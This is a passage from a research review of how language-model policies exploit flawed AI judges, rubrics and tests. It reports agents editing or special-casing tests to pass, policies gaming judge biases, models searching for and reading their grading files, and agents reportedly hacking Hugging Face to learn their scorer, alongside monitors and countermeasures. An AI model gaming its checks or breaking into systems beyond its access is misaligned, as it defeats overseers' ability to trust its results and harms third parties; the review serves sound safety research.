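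A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's answers with those of the policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores in medicine. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 less accurate and 2.91 less concise.

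The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to what a response should include, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer responses tended to meet more of the criteria for what to include, so the policy could learn from its scores to write longer responses without access to the criteria. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

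### Biases planted in the judge

The flaws in those judges were there already, and the researchers had to infer them from disagreements between models. Wang, Hao and colleagues instead planted one known bias at a time. They had described a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and they made the bias visible by calculating

training score = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the response has the favoured feature and 0 if it doesn't. The clean score came from an ordinary judge and served as the reference. In the main runs, α was 0.5, so a response with a clean score of 0.4 got 0.9 if it also had the feature.

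The average gap between the training and reference scores is therefore α times the share of responses with the feature. A gap of 0.1 means that a fifth of responses have it. Any natural bias in the clean judge affects both scores equally and cancels out, so the gap measures the planted bias exactly but can't reveal any other bias.

The researchers tried four biases on each of two training sets, HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited the judge in six of the eight runs. The table shows how the models scored on a benchmark for the kind of task they were trained on. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

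| Training | HealthBench score | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean judge | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 | Policy didn't exploit it |
| Bonus for a fixed format | Policy didn't exploit it | 27.3 |

All six models did worse than those trained with the clean judge. On HealthBench, two of the three still finished slightly above the untrained model, so an exploited bias can cancel much of the benefit of training without leaving the model worse than before. Because the judges were otherwise the same, this comparison is good evidence of the harm done by a planted bias. It doesn't measure how much greater the harm would have been if the policy had known about the bias.

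Once the policy had found a bias, some features spread much faster than others. On HealthBench, a favoured closing phrase went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring responses in 18 steps. In the instruction-following tasks, a favoured three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When the researchers asked the original model to use that format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A bias can therefore do less damage when the favoured feature is hard to produce, even after the policy has found the bias.

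Exploitation began sooner when the bonus was larger. For the closing phrase, it began at step 133 with α at 0.3, step 91 at 0.5 and step 70 at 1.0. Secrecy therefore gives less protection when a flaw is larger, because each chance discovery earns a larger reward.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A developer who has found several flaws in a judge may want to know which one a policy will exploit first. Lyu and colleagues predicted this from each flaw's exposure, which combines its starting share of responses with the judge's rate of accepting it. Their predictions were correct in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. They then ran six more experiments with two added flaws each, chosen so that exposure predicted one flaw would be exploited first and either starting share or acceptance rate alone predicted the other.

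| Predictor | Correct in the 12 main runs | Correct in the six two-flaw runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share alone | 2 | 4 |
| Acceptance alone | 6 | 2 |
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |

A flaw's starting frequency matters, but so does how often the judge accepts it. In one run, the policy mimicked a system message in 1.9% of responses and gave an empty explanation of why its answer was correct in 1.4%. The judge accepted the first pattern 30% of the time and the second 90%, so their exposures were 1.4 and 3.2 rewarded examples per step. The policy exploited the empty explanation first. In another run, it exploited a pattern that started at 2.1% with 61% acceptance before one that started at 0.6% with 90% acceptance.

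A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of a balanced set of answers correctly, and another graded 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as the answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. The accuracy test couldn't show this difference because ordinary answers rarely consist of a lone bracket.

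The time until exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so if secrecy halves how often a flaw appears, the policy should take about twice as long to start exploiting it.

Exposure predicted only which flaw the policy exploited first. In three of the six two-flaw runs, the other pattern became dominant 10 to 130 steps later, even though it had started with much lower exposure. In all three, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. A flaw's starting share therefore matters most early in training, and its acceptance rate matters more once the policy has begun to exploit the judge.

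All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy usually got wrong. On those problems, the judges accepted about a fifth of responses early in training, so an accepted trick stood out from the other responses in its group. On easy problems, they accepted almost two thirds, and training reinforced the same trick less than half as strongly.

Patching a known flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that blocked the flaw the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different flaw, starting 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

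These experiments also come close to testing the effect of leaked information about a judge. Several of the strings the researchers added to the policy's preliminary training contained the phrase that one of the judges uses to announce acceptance. Exploitation appeared in all three runs with added examples and in none of the three matching runs without them. The examples taught the policy to produce the strings but didn't show that a judge would accept them, so they differ from a description of the judge.

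### Leaving out part of the rubric

The judges in the studies so far score the whole rubric at every step. *Rubric Dropout* tests whether a judge becomes harder to exploit when it scores only part of the rubric. At each training step, the method randomly leaves out about 30% or 50% of the criteria for a prompt, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 responses to the prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison is fair. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

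The researchers trained the policies on medical and science questions and tested them on other benchmarks. For the largest policy with the full medical rubric, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score on the same questions kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The table gives results for this policy size, with late figures averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last column is the training judge's full-rubric score on the kind of question used in training.

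| Subject and share of criteria left out | Peak reference score | Late reference score | Late gap, in percentage points | Late score on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 98.0% |
| Medical, about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 97.8% |
| Medical, about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 97.6% |
| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 | 94.8% |
| Science, about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 | 96.3% |
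| Science, about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 | 95.7% |

Leaving out half the criteria reduced the late gap by about 2 points in medicine and 8 in science, but most of the gap remained. In science, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. The benefit lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data, but it was less consistent for smaller policies. For the smallest policy, leaving out half the medical criteria didn't change the late reference score and slightly widened the gap. With one run per condition, small differences like these could be due to chance.

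The method needs no extra judge calls, because the judge still rules on every criterion in a single call and the algorithm then ignores some of the verdicts. The score on training questions fell by at most 0.4 points in medicine and rose in science. Leaving out too much did hurt results in medicine, where ignoring 60% of the verdicts gave a late reference score half a point below the result with the full rubric.

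Randomly omitting criteria can weaken the incentive to take a shortcut, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one response uses a trick to meet a criterion worth 3 points, while another honestly meets two criteria worth 1 point each. Under the full rubric, the trick always wins 3 to 2. If the algorithm omits one of the three criteria at random, the trick wins 3 to 1 two times in three, but loses 2 to 0 when its own criterion is omitted. In a group of two, GRPO's rescaling gives the winner the same advantage whatever the margin, so the average push towards the trick falls to a third of its value under the full rubric.

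Because of this rescaling, the result is consistent with the earlier point that a hidden coin toss doesn't affect a policy that maximises its expected score. The paper offers a related intuition, that a shortcut is rewarded less reliably when the reward depends on a single criterion, but doesn't claim to have established the mechanism.

Random omission hides criteria only partly, because every criterion counts at some steps and the policy can eventually learn from all of them. Similar criteria can also stand in for each other. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are missing only 25% of the time. A variant that groups similar criteria and leaves them out together improved the reference score further. Withholding some criteria throughout training and using them only as a check would be stricter, but these results don't show how well that would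 work.

### Using one AI judge to check another

In most of these experiments, the evidence of exploitation comes from another AI judge. Even the HealthBench scores that Mahmoud and colleagues report came from GPT-4.1 applying the doctors' rubrics. If a trick fools both the training judge and the reference judge, the gap between their scores stays small and the exploitation goes unnoticed. This is a realistic concern because the researchers found that judges share types of mistake.

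A reference judge can also be wrong when it disagrees with the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, scoring perfect agreement as 100. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. GPT-OSS-120B did as well on this measure as the panel checking it, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B credited. The case against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it agreed less with the experts and its exploitation rate rose during training.

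*Rubric Dropout* relies on the shape of the curves for the same reason. A reference judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers the whole curve, but can't make it rise and then fall. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could, for instance if it marked down long answers and the answers kept getting longer. The panel's preferences without a rubric may also reflect how the judges were instructed. The researchers told them to rate conciseness and count false claims, so the significance of their preference for the original model depends partly on how much users care about those qualities.

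Checks against human judgment help most when they cover the responses that training produces. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies that had learned to exploit a judge. Two members of Wang, Hao and colleagues' team did grade responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lyu and colleagues had the most reliable reference, since a program could compare each maths answer with the known solution. The program matched a blind human check on 195 of 200 responses, but such programs aren't available for open-ended medical advice.

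Comparing responses over time can reveal exploitation that a score for a single response misses. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that searched training logs for habits that had become more common. It detected exploitation in all six affected runs without access to the clean scores. A simpler monitor that examined one training step at a time missed three of them, even when it could read the policy's reasoning. The researchers tested these detectors only on runs where exploitation had occurred, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

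Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable it found those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training score showed no sign of a problem. A developer could use this plateau as a signal to stop training. But the check treats the rubric as the standard, so it can't detect a policy exploiting flaws in the rubric.

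## What changes when the policy is told about its judge

A clean test of secrecy would train the same model twice against the same flawed judge and describe the judge to it in only one run. None of the results below comes from exactly this comparison. In the closest experiments, a policy sees its rubric for part of training, a coding agent can read the tests that will grade it, or a model learns about its scorer from invented documents.

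Some of these experiments show the policy a rubric, and others show it a description of the judge's flaws. Reading a rubric can improve the policy's answers as well as its score, because a rubric mostly describes what the developer wants. A description of the judge's flaws only helps the policy get a score it doesn't deserve.

### Showing the rubric, then taking it away

A weak model may never produce a good answer to a hard question, which leaves training with nothing to reinforce. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) address this with RuscaRL, a method that puts part of the rubric in the policy's prompt during training.

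The policy writes a group of answers to each question and sees a different share of the rubric for each one. With eight answers and a rubric of 14 criteria, it can see all 14 for the first answer, 12 for the second, and so on down to none for the last. These numbers shrink as training continues, so the maximum falls to seven criteria and then lower. The algorithm also updates the policy as if it had written every answer without the rubric, so that good answers become more probable when it has no rubric.

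*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares RuscaRL with ordinary rubric training, in which the policy never sees the rubric. Both methods used the same training prompts and calculated scores by adding up the weights of the satisfied criteria. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs of each method.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Rubric withheld | Rubric shown, then withdrawn |
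|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (writing) | 49.2 | 64.6 | 63.7 |
| Creative-v3 (writing) | 27.9 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | 12.9 | 17.3 | 18.2 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 26.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 65.2 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.1 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 51.8 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| Average | 39.2 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

Showing the rubric made almost no difference on average, and it didn't prevent exploitation. The researchers also scored the medical answers on doctor-written criteria that training didn't use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The untrained model scored 54.1. The policy that never saw the rubric fell to 26.0, and the paper reports that the policy trained with RuscaRL fell just as far.

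A likely reason is that both policies had the same incentive. The researchers measured that incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy that could read the rubric might have worked this out, but one that couldn't could still learn it from its scores.

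Changing how the criteria combined helped more than showing them to the policy. In the paper's own method, the judge credits a group of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them and does nothing to defeat their purpose, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score, with no loss on the ordinary rubric.

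RuscaRL withdraws the rubric, so by the end of training both policies work largely without it. A developer who left the rubric in the prompt might get a different result. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy satisfied far more criteria while it could read them, but the benefit doesn't seem to last once the rubric is gone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested a method in which a copy of the model reads the rubric and acts as a teacher. The policy learns to imitate the teacher without seeing the rubric, and no judge scores its answers. The policy trained this way averaged 36.6 on the seven benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.2, though this method had a smaller budget for generating answers.

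The quality of the rubric matters too. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares writing models fine-tuned with and without rubrics. Model-written rubrics raised the writing score by 0.091 when built in separate stages, but lowered it by 0.006 when written in a single step. Each kind of rubric also led to a different choice of training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the rubric.

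A developer can also disclose just a few criteria. In *RISE-RL* (2026), the policy first answers each question normally, and the method counts how many of its answers fail each criterion. The method then picks a few important criteria that the policy keeps failing, adds them to the prompt, and asks for more answers. This reveals much less than the full rubric, but the policy has the most to gain from these criteria, whether it actually meets them or only appears to.

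### Letting a coding agent read its tests

Exploitation is easier to measure in coding, where a researcher can write tests that no honest solution will pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. One altered test requires 3 where the instructions imply 2. The researchers told the agents to prioritize the instructions over the tests, so any agent that passed must have violated the instructions.

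In most of the experiments, agents could read and edit the tests. With this access, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of software repair tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and on 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that wrote unusually flexible code in case the tests checked for something unexpected.

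Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original tasks, where the tests were correct. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those tasks, but they could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected output.

Honest agents have good reasons to read tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) identifies two ways that seeing the tests for earlier requests helped coding agents. It helped them avoid breaking features that already worked, and it showed them the names and conventions that later work had to follow. An agent that names a function "total" will fail hidden tests that call "get_total", even if its arithmetic is right.

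Tests and AI judges both stand in for what the developer wants, and both can be wrong. But a test usually contains the exact expected answer, so an agent can copy it without solving the problem. A rubric item such as "names the main drug interaction" reveals less, because the policy still has to know which interaction that is. Some rubric items contain the answer, and showing those to a policy is much more like showing it a test.

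Being allowed to edit a test is more like being able to rewrite a judge's rubric than just knowing about the judge. On the tasks with contradictory tests, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. For these models, much of the benefit of hiding the tests may therefore have come from preventing tampering. Zhong and colleagues didn't train any of the models, so their results show how existing agents use information about a scorer, not what further training would teach them to do with it.

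Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed increased both honest success and cheating. Averaged over all models, success on the original software tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%.

Instructions sometimes had a much larger effect. On another set of programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. It could read the tests in both cases. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the software repair tasks, giving agents a way to hand a faulty task to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

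A developer who tells a policy about its judge's flaws also has to decide what to say about exploiting them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) varies this separately in its training design. Some versions of its prompt ask or allow the policy to exploit flaws, and others forbid it or call it a sign of dangerous misalignment. A neutral version only describes the methods that models have used.

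### Teaching a model about its scorer from documents

Researchers imitate a leak of information about a judge into pretraining data by fine-tuning a model on invented documents. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used documents about supposed biases in reward models. The model learned to exploit those biases, including some that its training had never rewarded. Højmark and colleagues used a closely related method to change o3's beliefs about its grader. They cite the 2025 paper as showing that models generalise from such beliefs to behaviour that matches them.

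This is the clearest sign that leaked information about a judge's flaws could do harm by making flawed answers more common from the start. But Marks and colleagues deliberately built a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find, so their result doesn't show how strong the effect of an accidental leak would be.

A model may know a fact about its grader without using it. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models could state the invented preferences when asked, but often failed to use them in coding tasks. The researchers changed the fine-tuning to make the facts more prominent, but recall remained low in some tasks. Each set of invented beliefs took about 4,600 documents to train, so a rubric that appears once in a large pretraining corpus could easily have no effect.

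The response also depends on what the model has already learned. Højmark and colleagues gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b documents in which the grader preferred one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and another party preferred the opposite. On average, swapping the two preferences shifted the model's behaviour 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference. The shift was 86 points for a copy trained to cheat on tests. The same disclosure may therefore be much riskier for a policy that has already learned to exploit its scorer.

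Information about a judge can also change what a model thinks other people want. In a preliminary experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a particular coding style. The model concluded that the leadership wanted that style too. Similarly, a policy that learns its judge favours long answers might infer that users like them, and write long answers in an honest attempt to help.

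At Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested broader claims in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using two sets of invented documents. One set describes Claude as always exploiting its reward when it can and Anthropic's training environments as vulnerable, while the other describes Claude as never doing so and the environments as secure. Neither set contains examples of reward hacking.

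The researchers then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat. One task was to write a highly persuasive phone review, and exaggerating the phone's features counted as reward hacking. The table shows the results for a Haiku model and the XL model from an internal series of different sizes.

| | No documents | Claude exploits its reward | Claude never exploits its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
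| XL: responses with reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku: responses with reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL: responses with reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: responses with reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Even the reassuring documents made the models reason about reward more often. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents describe following the user's intentions as the best way to maximise reward.

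The effects weren't consistent across model sizes. One smaller model didn't cheat more after reading that Claude exploits its reward, and another didn't cheat less after reading that Claude never does. The criteria for cheating were also vague enough for some honest answers to meet them. More realistic training afterwards removed nearly all of the increase in the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting a test, and left at most slight increases in ordinary reward hacking.

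Hu and colleagues also trained some models with a grader that accepted both honest and cheating solutions. This training made all of them cheat more, whatever documents they had read beforehand. Those that had read about Claude exploiting its reward reasoned about reward far more often than the others. The documents therefore seem to have influenced how the models reasoned about cheating more than whether they learned to cheat.

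These documents make claims about Claude's character as well as its training, so the models may have been acting out a description of themselves. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by describing only what the grader and others preferred. When Hu and colleagues trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, those that had read either set of documents about reward ended with lower scores than those that had read neither. Fine-tuning on the documents had also reduced the models' general abilities, which may explain the difference.

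Teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable doesn't appear to stop it from becoming misaligned in other ways when it learns to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses, but the documents did not provide the protection the researchers hoped for.

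### Giving an agent a reason to look

Secrecy carries the opposite risk, because a capable agent may try to find out what the developer has withheld. In an invented example, an agent expects to score 0.6 without the rubric, 0.8 with it, and 0.9 if it also knows the judge's flaws. It counts the effort of searching for all this information as a loss of 0.2. Searching is worthwhile if the rubric is hidden, because it would raise the score by 0.3, but not if the rubric is published, because it would then add only 0.1. If the effort counted as a loss of less than 0.1, the agent would have reason to search either way, so publishing the rubric can't replace securing the judge.

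In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 from its capabilities training searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. In one example, a model found a grading file and added unrelated code because the file checked for it.

A far more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their scorer worked. It based the report on six days of work at OpenAI by two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research.

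The incident shows that agents can go to great and harmful lengths to learn about a scorer. It doesn't show that secrecy caused this, because there was no comparison group of agents that knew how the scorer worked. Those agents might have had no reason to attack anyone, or they might have used their knowledge to cheat more efficiently. A single incident also can't show how often other agents would behave this way.

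The agents' earlier training may be a better explanation. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew it could exploit. The resulting model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, including one based on the Hugging Face incident. The version from before this training never did. If hiding the answers had been enough to provoke an attack, that version should have attacked too. The researchers tentatively concluded that rewarding exploitation during training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents.

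Secrecy could still play a role once a model has learned to pursue its score by any means, since such a model has more reason to break in if it can't otherwise learn how to score well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether specific training runs reinforced this kind of misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of training, researchers would also have to give identically trained agents different amounts of information about their scorer.
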